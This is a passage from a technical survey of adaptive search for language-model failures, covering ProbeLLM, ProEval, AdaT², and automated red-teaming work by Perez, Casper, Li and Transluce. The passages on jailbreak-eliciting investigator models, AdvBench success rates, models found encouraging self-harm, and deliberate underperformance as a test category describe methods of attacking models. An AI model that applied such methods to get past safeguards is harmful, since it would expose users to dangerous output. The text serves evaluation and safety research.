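Suppose a parent has 20 visits. Child A has produced 6 failures in 10 tests and child B has produced 1 in 2, with the other eight visits spread over other children. With β = 1, A scores 0.6 + √(log 20 / 10), or about 1.15, and B scores 0.5 + √(log 20 / 2), or about 1.72. The search chooses B despite its lower failure rate, because B has had only two tests and its true rate could be well above A's. If the model passes the next two tests under B, B's score falls to about 1.13 while A's rises slightly to 1.16, and the search chooses A. With β below about 0.15,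 the search would have chosen A from the start.

The two trees use different instructions for writing questions. For a Macro step, the software converts the existing questions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It clusters these, takes the most central question from each cluster, and prompts the tester model to write a question on a topic different from all of theirs. For a Micro step, the tester model changes details of the chosen question but keeps its topic. In both cases the tester model can search the web and run Python code to work out the reference answer. GPT-5.2 then judges the target's answer against that reference. This setup limits the search to questions with a definite answer.

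*ProbeLLM* includes a proof that the average loss from choosing worse branches falls to zero as the budget grows. The proof is little help at realistic budgets because it relies on a standard bound on how often the rule picks an inferior child. For a child whose failure rate is 20 percentage points below the best, that bound is more than 900 picks, even in a run of only 100 tests. The proof also concerns the failure rate, not the number of failure modes, so a branch where every question fails keeps a high score even if all the failures have the same cause. The Macro tree and a limit on the number of children per node help counter this, but the rule itself adds nothing to a branch's score for finding a new failure mode.

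### Turning failures into failure modes

After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures by both question and error. A language model first writes a short description of each error, based on the difference between the target's answer and the reference. The software then computes a single embedding of the question and this description together. Comparing only the questions would mostly recover their topics, so two database questions would be grouped together even if the target had made unrelated mistakes on them.

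HDBSCAN, a clustering method, finds dense groups among these embeddings. It does not need the number of groups in advance, and it leaves isolated points ungrouped.

A language model then describes each cluster in words. Given only failures, it could easily make the description too broad, as in the earlier negation example. ProbeLLM gives it about three failures from the center of the cluster and several from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The contrast should help the language model identify where the failures stop. However, the correctly answered questions come only from those the search tried, so the boundary is vague where it tried few.

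One resulting failure mode is in database design. When asked to design a library database without redundant data, the target created a separate table of authors but also left an author column in the table of books, so correcting an author's name would mean changing it in two places. Another is in long chains of 32-bit arithmetic, where one early mistake makes the final value wrong and the target doesn't catch the error when it checks its work.

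A second theorem is meant to justify the Micro step. If each variant of a failing question fails independently with probability at least p, then n variants produce at least one more failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3 and five variants, this lower bound is 83%. But independence is doubtful when one model writes all the variants from one question, and a second failure does not show that both failures have the same cause.

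### What ProbeLLM found

The main experiment covered 12 target models. The starting questions came from five benchmarks, which test academic knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), short Python programs (MBPP), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each target received 100 tests per benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the tester model. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on questions derived from SuperGLUE to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on those derived from MBPP.

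*ProbeLLM* also reports results for two earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B. AutoDetect infers topics from low-scoring answers and writes harder questions about them. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single prompt based on the target's replies. The average error rate across the five benchmarks was 80% with ProbeLLM, 50% with AutoDetect and 41% with PAIR. The comparison isn't very informative about the selection rule, because PAIR was built to get around safety training and the three methods differ in their starting questions, tools and stopping rules.

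The table compares failures found by ProbeLLM with failures on the existing benchmarks. The number of grouped failures is the number of clusters multiplied by their average size. The cluster counts are more relevant to finding distinct failure modes.

| Target model | Clusters, existing benchmarks | Clusters, ProbeLLM | Grouped failures, existing benchmarks | Grouped failures, ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
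| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 19 | 241 | 239 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 18 | 150 | 191 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 | 228 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 | 121 | 108 |

For Llama, nearly the same number of failures formed 19 clusters instead of 4, so the difference isn't just due to having more failures. But the Micro tree is designed to write variants of the same question, and density-based clustering tends to put each family of variants in its own cluster. Some of the 19 clusters may therefore come from how the search writes questions rather than from separate weaknesses in the model.

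Among the five targets with published figures, the share of failures that did not fit into any cluster ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama, it was 37%, compared with 61% for failures found by AutoDetect and 77% for those found by PAIR. The clusters also changed somewhat with HDBSCAN's settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the target.

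Five people with a technical background checked samples of the results. They rated 93.6% of the questions answerable and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with every judge verdict they reviewed. They picked out the odd one 93% of the time when shown four failures from one cluster and one from another. They rated the written descriptions 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples, specificity and usefulness. These checks show that the descriptions fit the failures already found, but not that the target would fail on new questions that match the descriptions.

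The search was cheap. On average, a test cost less than $0.10, so the 500 tests for one target would cost less than $50.

Several of the targets were already old at the time of the experiment, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2024, so a separate comparison of model generations gives a better idea of the trend. Over four of the benchmarks, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. The number of clusters also depended on which model wrote the questions. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them instead, GPT-5.2 had a similar error rate, 32%, but its failures formed 10 clusters.

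### Harder questions and wrong answer keys

A high error rate on generated questions partly reflects how hard the questions are. The search grows its trees from questions the target model has already failed, and on four of the five benchmarks the error rate rose as the trees grew deeper. One of GPT-5.2's clusters was about hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy, which few users will ask about. A model can have an error rate of 29% on such questions and a very low error rate in ordinary use.

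Wrong reference answers can also distort the rate. If 6.4% of the references are wrong and the target answers all of those questions correctly, they would account for about a fifth of GPT-5.2's recorded failures. The true effect may be smaller, or wrong references may even reduce the number of recorded failures. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write questions and reference answers for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. They solved 80 of the questions themselves and found eight wrong references. The target gave the same wrong answer as the reference on five of those eight questions, so the judge would have recorded a pass. It gave a different wrong answer on two and the right answer, though with flawed reasoning, on only one. The wrong references therefore concealed more failures than they falsely added.

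This pattern might reverse when the tester model is weaker than the target. In the ProbeLLM experiments, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 46% when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions and 32% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 56% and 31%. *ProbeLLM* interprets the higher rates as richer failures, but wrong reference answers from the weaker tester model could also produce them. The human checks are not broken down by tester model, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger tester models found more failures.

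### How much does the selection rule contribute?

*ProbeLLM* doesn't report a version that picks nodes at random, so its results can't show how much the upper-confidence rule helps. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, ran this kind of comparison on assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. Their search keeps an upper-confidence score for each type of reasoning a question can require, such as recalling who made a proposal or which topic came up first. In each of 20 rounds, a language model acting as planner uses the scores and earlier results to pick ten types of reasoning to test. Another model writes the questions, and a filter removes those that a meeting participant would be unlikely to ask. The judge sees only the transcript, question and answer, so the scores and earlier results can't influence its verdict.

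On five transcripts, 7.1% of the questions exposed a failure when the planner chose the types of reasoning, compared with 2.9% when the software chose them at random. The two versions found about the same number of failures in the first round, and the gap widened as results accumulated, which suggests that the planner was learning from them. Of 200 questions written all at once, without feedback, 4.5% exposed a failure. By this measure, well over half of the gain over random choice came from feedback, and the rest came from a language model's initial estimate of which questions are hard.

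Removing the upper-confidence scores but keeping the planner lowered the rate only to 6.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planner still had access to earlier results and apparently inferred from them most of the information the scores would have provided. When a capable language model runs the search, access to earlier results may matter more than the exact rule for using them.

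Over 20 transcripts, Khairy and colleagues found failures on 5.2% of questions for GPT-5.2's chat version, compared with ProbeLLM's 29%. The gap is partly due to the different tasks, but a filter for natural questions probably accounts for some of it too.

*ProEval* chooses separately which earlier questions the tester model should imitate and which topic it should write about. To choose the questions, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for each untested question and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The Gaussian process learns from other models' results which questions tend to cause failures in the same models. Among the questions that the model under test is likely to fail, the search selects those with the most uncertain predictions and asks the tester model for a new, harder question with the same features.

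With examples chosen this way, 27.7% of new grade-school math questions exposed a failure in Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same instruction but random examples, only 6.3% did, so asking for harder questions had little effect by itself. On yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, the rates were 40.3% with chosen examples and 22.3% with random ones.

Huang and colleagues then added an upper-confidence rule to choose the topic. The failure rate rose to 31.3% in math but fell to 26.0% on the yes-or-no questions. The diversity of the failures, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.71 to 0.74 on the yes-or-no questions and stayed at 0.73 in math. The instruction to write a new question had already spread the failures over many topics, so the rule could add little diversity.

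### Choosing tests that differ from earlier ones

The upper-confidence rule needs some results before it can distinguish between branches. Adaptive random testing, a method from ordinary software testing, can start without any. It assumes that failing inputs lie close together, so if an input passes, nearby inputs will probably pass too, and the next test should be far away.

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, applied this idea to prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for the user's input. Their method selects inputs from an existing pool and does not write new ones. At each step it draws some candidates at random, measures each one's distance to the closest input already tested, and runs the one with the largest distance.

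The basic method considers which inputs it has tested but not their results, so it is not adaptive search in the sense used here. Yoon and colleagues also tried a version that measures distance only from inputs that passed, so a candidate is not penalized for being close to an earlier failure. This version can find many similar failures, which the basic method tries to avoid, but Yoon and colleagues consider them useful. In one of their examples, a model twice classified a company as a building because the text mentioned locations. The second case makes it easier for a developer to spot the pattern and correct the instructions.

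The results depend heavily on how the method measures distance. Compression distance worked best overall. It treats two texts as similar if a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them alone. Yoon and colleagues scored each ordering of the tests from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared, with a random order scoring about 50. Across 46 templates, compression distance raised the average score by 7.24%, to about 53.5. Measuring distance only from passing tests added another 0.96% on average.

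Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the task. On a task about following directions to a destination, the score rose from 48 to 83. On a logic task with three objects, it fell from 50 to 36, so a tester would have found failures sooner by choosing at random. Distance helps when it tracks the property that causes failures, which a tester usually doesn't know beforehand. The method also can't find a rare failure region unless the pool contains at least one query from it.

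### Testing the conditions in an agent's policy

A customer-service agent follows written rules, which can guide the search for failures. For example, an airline's policy might require all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. A customer with two flights could then move both to economy, but not just one. The two requests can be worded almost identically, so a search that favors inputs that differ greatly from one another might never try both.

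*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests such conditions without access to the written policy. A language model first holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent. From the agent's replies, it extracts statements that each describe one condition and the behavior expected when it holds. The tester model then writes a test for a statement combined with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail or making two related values equal. The retail domain has 126 statements, which gives 11,466 pairs, and a run may try at most 400 of them.

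AdaT² chooses the statement least similar to those it has already used. To choose the instruction k, it uses a relative of the upper-confidence rule and picks the highest value of

q(θ_k) × q(μ_k) × 0.5^(m_k).

Here θ_k is the probability that the instruction can be applied to a statement, μ_k is the expected reward from the resulting test, and m_k is the number of earlier attempts with the instruction. The function q returns an optimistic estimate, which is far above the average when the instruction has few results. The last factor halves the score after each attempt, so three attempts reduce it to an eighth.

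The reward is unusual for a search for failures because it favors tests that the agent passes. A pass earns 1, an inconclusive result 0.5 and a failure 0. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent mostly follows its policy, so a failed test often means that the test itself is wrong. Rewarding passes steers the search toward valid tests but also, as they acknowledge, away from instructions that expose real faults. This seems to have done limited damage in their experiments. A human expert confirmed 12 cases in which the agent broke its policy, and 10 of them came from tests written with these instructions.

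Lin and colleagues measured how well the tests catch new faults by changing one policy passage at a time in copies of the agent. The tests from AdaT² caught all eight changes in the airline domain and four of eight in retail. Those from AgentEval, an earlier tool that writes tests from a map of the conversations, caught five in airline and two in retail. AdaT² had more than three times as many tests, which probably explains part of its advantage. Between 63% and 83% of AdaT²'s tests were valid and checked behavior that the agent's instructions, code or knowledge base defined, compared with 48% to 68% for AgentEval.

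The selection rule mainly reduced the number of attempts. AdaT² needed about 52 attempts to produce 50 tests, while random selection needed 70 to 75 because it often picked instructions that didn't apply. Most other learning rules covered about as many conditions, and their tests were equally valid. A fixed ranking that ignored all results needed about as few attempts, but its tests were less often valid in the airline domain.

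In every domain, the tests included both met and unmet cases for fewer than a quarter of the conditions they reached. For the rest, an agent could pass while ignoring the condition. For example, an airline agent that agrees to every cabin change will pass a test that only asks it to move both flights to economy.

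## When does automated red-teaming find regions and not only single prompts?

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In automated red-teaming, a tester model writes queries meant to make the target model misbehave, for example by insulting the user or giving dangerous advice. This usually produces a list of successful prompts and an attack success rate, but the list doesn't show whether the prompts exploit many different weaknesses or the same one.

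Slice discovery deals with a similar problem, but it starts from a fixed set of examples with known correct answers, whereas red-teaming builds its dataset during the search, as the tester model writes queries and the judge labels the replies. A developer can find regions in this dataset by clustering the prompts that caused failures, or by having the tester model name topics and measuring the failure rate on each. The developer can also train the tester model until many of its queries cause failures, and then treat the tester itself as a description of the region, since each new query it generates will probably cause a failure too.

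The analogy to a fixed dataset has limits. When a model is wrong on 30% of a slice in a fixed dataset, we can expect about the same rate on new examples from the same source. In red-teaming, the rate also depends on which queries the tester model generates, so a different tester model may get a very different rate on the same slice. A search that is rewarded for every reported failure will also drift toward queries that the judge wrongly labels as failures. A fixed dataset avoids this problem because its examples don't change in response to the judge. But a tester model can write a hundred queries from a slice so rare that a fixed dataset would probably contain none.

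### Half a million questions for a chatbot

The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a DeepMind chatbot for offensive replies. The chatbot was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with a written introduction telling it how to behave. The tester model was Gopher without that introduction. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, served as the judge and estimated the probability r that a reply was offensive.

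Perez and colleagues generated questions in four ways. In the simplest, they gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. This produced 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) got an offensive reply.

The other three methods are adaptive because they build on these results. The first puts five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), so a question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. The second fine-tunes the tester model on the questions that caused failures. The third uses reinforcement learning, which gives the tester model a higher reward for questions with higher r and so makes it more likely to write similar ones. Putting examples in the prompt raised the failure rate with little loss of variety. Fine-tuning raised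 it by about as much but made the questions more alike. Reinforcement learning raised it the most, to over 40%.

Perez and colleagues grouped the 18,444 questions from the first method into 100 clusters, using the average of each question's word embeddings, to see what the failures had in common. One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do if its actions had no consequences, and another contained questions about mistakes and embarrassing moments. The researchers concluded that the chatbot tends to go along with a dubious premise, and suggested adding training examples in which a speaker rejects one. A developer can act on this pattern more easily than on a list of individual questions.

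These clusters are weaker evidence of regions than they may seem. K-means returns the 100 clusters requested whether or not there are 100 kinds of failure. The clusters also contain only failures, so they don't show how often similar questions pass. Assigning each of the roughly 480,000 questions that passed to its nearest cluster would give every cluster a failure rate, which a developer could compare with the overall 3.7%.

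The search also found phrases that people had not tried. Of the 100 noun phrases that most often led to offensive replies when they appeared in generated questions, 35 never appeared in the human-written conversations. This may be partly because those conversations included only 2,598 opening questions.

### Comparing groups of people

Another experiment by Perez and colleagues comes closer to slice discovery. They wanted to find groups of people whom the chatbot discusses offensively, including groups that no developer had thought to check. Gopher started from a list of 31 groups and wrote 10,000 more. It also wrote 100,000 questions with a blank for the group's name. The researchers then asked the chatbot the same questions about different groups and compared the share of offensive replies for each group.

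This avoids both problems with the clusters. Each slice is described from the start by the name of its group, and the comparison counts passes as well as failures. Because every group gets the same questions, a difference between two groups can't come from one getting more provocative questions.

The chatbot often spoke offensively about majority groups such as white men, and favorably about Jains and Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues suspected that the written introduction had caused this. A developer who tested only for prejudice against minorities would have missed this pattern. Some of the generated groups, such as gnomes and people who like brunch, were not useful, and Perez and colleagues recommend using the list only to suggest candidates for a person to review.

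Naming the topic in words also makes it easy to switch the search to a new topic. With a prompt for questions about phone numbers and a simple pattern-matching program to check the replies, the same method found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000. Some were real helpline or hospital numbers that the chatbot gave in the wrong context, for instance as its own.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows the search

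The questions from the reinforcement learning run with a failure rate of over 40% lacked variety. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, usually in some version of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*.

A collapsed tester model can still find a failure region. If 40% of all its questions led to failures, and only 22% lacked the word "invisible", then at least 18% of all questions both contained the word and led to failures. The failure rate among questions with "invisible" was therefore at least 18/78, or 23%, about six times the rate for the original questions. This meets the definition of a failure region, at least for questions written by this tester model. However, the collapsed model no longer reveals the other regions.

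The narrowing follows from the objective. If the only aim is a high average reward, the best tester model writes the single most effective query every time. To prevent this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the tester model's starting distribution g₀. For a penalty with weight β, the ideal result of training is a known formula:

g(x) ∝ g₀(x) × e^(reward(x)/β).

Suppose two kinds of question are equally common at the start, and one earns a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.8. With a penalty of β = 1, the trained model writes the first kind 1.2 times as often as the second, and with β = 0.02, about 22,000 times as often. The second kind nearly disappears, though the target model fails on it almost as badly. Perez and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the penalty. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as hard for the chatbot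 as those written by paid human attackers.

### When nobody has defined the failure

Perez and colleagues had a classifier that could recognize offensive replies. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that testers often have no such classifier. Testers may have only a vague idea of what could go wrong, and the model may fail in ways nobody expected. Casper and colleagues add that a good classifier would make red-teaming less valuable, because a developer could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs.

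The second part of this objection seems too strong. Filters make mistakes, and the classifiers that Casper and colleagues trained to spot toxic sentences recognized only 76% of them. Finding a region also helps a developer fix the cause. But the first part is hard to dispute, especially for false statements, which no program can reliably detect.

Their method has three steps. In *Explore*, the testers collect many outputs from the target model and cluster them by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They do this before anyone has decided what counts as a failure. They then sample equally from every cluster so that unusual outputs are well represented. In *Establish*, people read this sample, decide which labels it needs, and label it. The testers then train a classifier on the labels. In *Exploit*, they use reinforcement learning to train a tester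 model to write prompts whose outputs the classifier marks as harmful.

Casper and colleagues applied this to false statements by GPT-3. They had planned to label statements as true or false by common knowledge, but when they read the sample, they found many that were neither, such as opinions and vague claims, so they added a third label. In the resulting set of 20,000 statements, 60% were true, 22% false and 18% neither. Two people labeled each statement. They agreed on 60.5% of the statements and directly contradicted each other on 11.7%, which shows that it was still unclear what counted as a failure.

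The new labels made a large difference to the search. For comparison, Casper and colleagues also trained a classifier on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The tester model rewarded by that classifier produced toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably marked as false, so the search had found a failure region of the classifier. With the classifier trained on the new labels, the tester model wrote prompts about American politics, and GPT-3's replies touched on subjects common in misinformation. Whether GPT-3 is less accurate on these subjects depends on how well the new classifier labels political statements.

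To keep the prompts varied, Casper and colleagues rewarded the tester model for writing prompts that differed from others in the same batch. They tested this on GPT-2-xl, an older model, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of the human labelers. With the diversity reward, 31% of outputs were toxic, compared with less than 1% when the model had no prompt. Without the diversity reward, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you" and none led to a toxic output, so mode collapse can also keep a tester from finding any failure region.

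The Explore step works best for failures that are fairly common, because people can only write labels for types of output they have seen. The sample in the GPT-2 experiment had 80,000 sentences, so a type of output that makes up one sentence in a million would have had about an 8% chance of appearing in it.

### Sampling prompts for a chosen behavior

The tester models described so far look for one kind of failure. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an "investigator model" that takes a description of a behavior and writes prompts to produce it. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the same model can be used for thousands of behaviors without a new search for each.

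In the basic version, the behavior is an exact piece of text y, and the investigator g writes a prompt x that should make the target model p produce it. Li and colleagues train g to maximize

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ H(g) + β₂ E[log p(x)].

The first term rewards prompts that make y likely. The second, the entropy H(g), rewards variety. The third rewards fluent prompts, since p(x) is the probability the target model assigns to the prompt as a piece of text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, Bayes' rule turns the sum for a given y into

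log p(y) − KL(g(x | y) ‖ p(x | y)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible investigator therefore samples from p(x | y), which produces each prompt in proportion to how often it would come before y if prompts were drawn from p(x). In this ideal case, the trained model is exactly a distribution over failing prompts. Common prompts with a moderate risk of producing y would appear often in it, while very strange prompts would be rare even if they easily provoke y.

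In practice, the result is some way from this ideal. The distribution p(x) describes text as the target model would write it, not the queries that users send. Li and colleagues also used smaller weights in their first experiment, β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1. The ideal investigator is then proportional to

p(y | x)^(1/0.6) × p(x)^(0.1/0.6).

With these weights, if two prompts work equally well but one is a million times less common, the investigator still writes the rarer one a tenth as often as the other. The weights therefore discard most of the information about how common a failing query is.

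### Training an investigator

Finding a prompt that produces a given output is hard, but getting the output for a given prompt takes only one run of the target model. Li and colleagues therefore created training data by having the target model, Llama-3.1 8B, continue a million passages of web text. They then trained a second copy of Llama to predict each passage from its continuation. Given a desired output, this *reverse model* writes prompts on the right subject, but they seldom make the target model produce that exact output.

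The next stage is preference training. The investigator writes several prompts for the same y, and the software compares them in pairs. The winner x_w is the prompt that makes y more likely, and the loser is x_l. The method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the investigator to maximize

log σ( β log[g(x_w | y) / g_ref(x_w | y)] − β log[g(x_l | y) / g_ref(x_l | y)] ),

where g_ref is the investigator before this round of training and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression increases when the investigator gives more probability to winners and less to losers, relative to where it started.

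Preference training also led to mode collapse. Some investigators mostly wrote prompts that asked the target to repeat the text, which is an effective strategy but an uninteresting one. Li and colleagues therefore train in several rounds, and penalize each round for prompts that earlier rounds would have written. The reward becomes

log p(y | x) − λ log ḡ(x | y),

where ḡ is the average of the investigators so far. With λ = 0.5, as in this experiment, suppose that earlier rounds would write prompt A once in 100 attempts and prompt B once in a million. B then earns a higher reward than A unless it is more than 100 times worse at producing y. After each round, the new investigator joins the average. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimization method that repeatedly solves a simplified problem and mixes the solution into the current answer.

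Li and colleagues tested each stage on 4,096 texts that the target model had produced from known prompts. A score closer to zero means the prompts made the text more likely.

| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (preference training) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
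| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Round 1 has the best average but less than half the entropy of the reverse model. Later rounds found other strategies, such as opening with a table of relevant facts. The combined investigator does worse than round 1 on average but does best when it can try several prompts, because different strategies work for different texts.

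With up to 25 prompts per request, the investigator succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench after round 1 and on 80% to 88% after each later round. The investigator from each round had an entropy below 0.6, while all of them combined had an entropy of 2.08. Most of the variety is therefore between rounds, and each round converges on its own approach. A developer could treat each round as one candidate region, defined by the form of the request rather than its subject. However, the penalty applies to the wording of prompts, so two rounds could still exploit the same underlying weakness.

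The investigator's initial training data also affects what it finds. For the harmful requests, Li and colleagues trained the reverse model on real conversations with chatbots, some of which may contain attacks that people had invented. The resulting prompts worked on Llama-3.1 8B for 100% of requests and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26%. When they used synthetic conversations instead, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama but fell to zero on Claude. This suggests that the prompts that worked on both models relied heavily on human ideas.

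Most behaviors can't be reduced to one exact text, so Li and colleagues also trained investigators on written criteria. One model proposes a reply that would meet the criterion, and a second looks for a prompt that leads to this reply. With 3,600 criteria based on common misconceptions, the full method made the target support the misconception in 85% of cases, counting a success if at least one of 25 prompts worked. Reverse models without further training reached 82%.

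One of the published examples casts some doubt on these figures. It involved the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt read like a first-person horror story, and the target continued in the same style. The example counts as a hallucination, though many developers would call it fiction. The same small Llama model served as both target and judge.

### Rewarding behaviors that almost never appear

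Reinforcement learning on the target's own replies works only if some of those replies are failures. Suppose one prompt makes the target encourage self-harm once in a million replies, and a better prompt does so once in ten thousand. If the tester model samples 1,000 replies to each, the first prompt produces no failures 99.9% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Both prompts usually earn a reward of zero, so the tester model can't learn that the second is a hundred times better.

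The nonprofit lab Transluce worked on this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. As Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains, its method takes replies from a separate *proposal model* to get a smoother reward, which is a mathematical lower bound called the propensity bound. The proposal model q is one that shows the behavior readily, such as a modified copy of the target. The software samples a reply y from q and calculates how likely the real target p would have been to write it. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the reward for a prompt x as

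λ S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x), with y drawn from q.

S is the judge's score. In their version it is zero when the reply fully shows the behavior and negative otherwise, and λ sets its weight. The formula follows from two steps. The quantity of interest is the average of e^(λS) over the target's own replies. It counts a full example of the behavior as 1 and a clear non-example as almost 0, so it is close to the elicitation probability. Drawing replies from q instead of p gives the same average if each reply is weighted by p/q:

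log E_p[e^(λS)] = log E_q[e^(λS) × p/q].

Jensen's inequality then says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm curve bends downward. Hence

log E_q[e^(λS) × p/q] ≥ E_q[λS + log p − log q].

The right-hand side is the average reward, so raising it raises a lower bound on how readily the target shows the behavior.

Suppose that 100 different replies count as failures and the target gives each with probability 10⁻⁸, so the total probability of failure is 10⁻⁶. If the proposal model picks evenly among these replies, p/q is always 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. The bound then equals the true probability, and a single sample is enough to find it. If the proposal model always writes the same one of the 100 replies, p/q is 10⁻⁸. The bound is then a hundred times too low, but it is still valid and still rises when a new prompt makes that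 reply more likely.

A high bound is therefore evidence that the target is prone to the behavior, but a low one may only mean that the proposal model writes replies unlike those the target would give. The method also requires the probability that the target assigns to a reply another model wrote. Anyone can calculate this for open-weight models, but many commercial services don't provide it.

According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that profiles research organizations, Transluce used the bound to train tester models against open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The tester models found worrying behaviors that nobody had known about, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. In Schwettmann's example, the tester model wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking for advice, and a Qwen model recommended self-injury. When Burzyński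 and colleagues used the bound, tester models trained on one behavior at a time mostly failed, but those trained on several had the highest success rates of the methods they compared.

A single disturbing reply doesn't show how large the region around it is. Schwettmann describes early work on this, in which Transluce changes one feature of the scenario at a time and measures how the target's reply changes. If harmful advice persists when the user's age and writing style change but disappears when the user sounds calm, the developer can begin to describe the region. Investigators can also be agents that choose among tools, instead of models trained to write one prompt. *AuditBench* (2026) measures how well such agents find planted behaviors.

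### Making coverage part of the goal

A tester can also make variety a requirement of the search. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for the set of prompts with the highest total severity. The set can't exceed a maximum size, its prompts must differ from one another by a minimum amount, and it must cover enough of six failure categories, which include leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming on tests. A category counts as covered when at least one prompt in it scores above a threshold.

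The search begins with separate prompts for each category. A language model then changes their words, sentence structure or context, and the software keeps a new version if it causes a more severe failure or differs enough from the rest. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the search found 47 validated failures across all six categories. Human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. Fixed templates produced 18, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automatic method, produced 23. When Wei and colleagues removed the diversity constraint, the search converged on a few templates, and without the coverage constraint it missed whole categories.

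These counts are so small that, even if all the failures were independent, a true ratio anywhere from about two to seven would be compatible with 47 and 12. The coverage constraint is also easy to meet, since six prompts are enough if each falls in a different category. Because people chose the categories in advance, covering them all doesn't mean the search discovered a slice. The count of new attack patterns, 12 among the 47 failures, better indicates how many distinct weaknesses the search found.

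This kind of search is related to quality-diversity methods, which keep the best example found in each cell of a grid instead of only the best example overall. With a grid of topics and prompt styles, the search doesn't discard a failure region just because another earns more reward. But it only separates failures along the dimensions someone chose for the grid.

### From the attacker's failure rate to the users'

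Suppose that red-teaming identifies a topic on which 40% of the tester model's queries cause a failure, and that this topic makes up one in a million of the queries users send. If users' queries on the topic fail as often as the tester model's, the topic contributes

0.4 × 1/1,000,000 = 4 failures per 10 million queries.

At a billion queries a day, that would be 400 failures daily. A topic that made up one query in a thousand and had a failure rate of only 4% would cause 40,000.

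The 40% failure rate is probably too high for users' queries, because the tester model was trained to find queries that fail. If only 2% of users' queries on the topic fail, there are 20 failures a day, not 400. A developer can measure this rate with ordinary queries on the topic, provided the red-teaming has produced a description of that topic. With only a list of successful prompts, the developer has no clear way to decide which ordinary queries belong to the region, and so can't estimate either number.

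Schwettmann acknowledges that investigators learn which situations lead to a behavior but not how likely those situations are in the real world. A developer with access to real conversations can measure the behavior in them directly. Transluce is also building simulated users, which allow comparisons between models, but the results depend on how closely those users resemble real ones.

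## How are single failures grouped into regions that can be described?

A developer can't tell from a list of failing prompts what to fix or which other queries will fail. In an example from *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 is asked whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answers Montreal. The model might be wrong only about Montreal, or it might assume that colder places lie further north. When asked about moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, GPT-5 answers that this would mean going south, though Paris is slightly further north, so the model may well be confusing cold with north.

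In ordinary software, a single failing input counts as a bug. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* points out that developers judge machine-learning models by their accuracy over a distribution, so a single mistake matters mainly because it may be part of a pattern. Developers then have to test other examples to see whether it is.

### From single cases to a described slice

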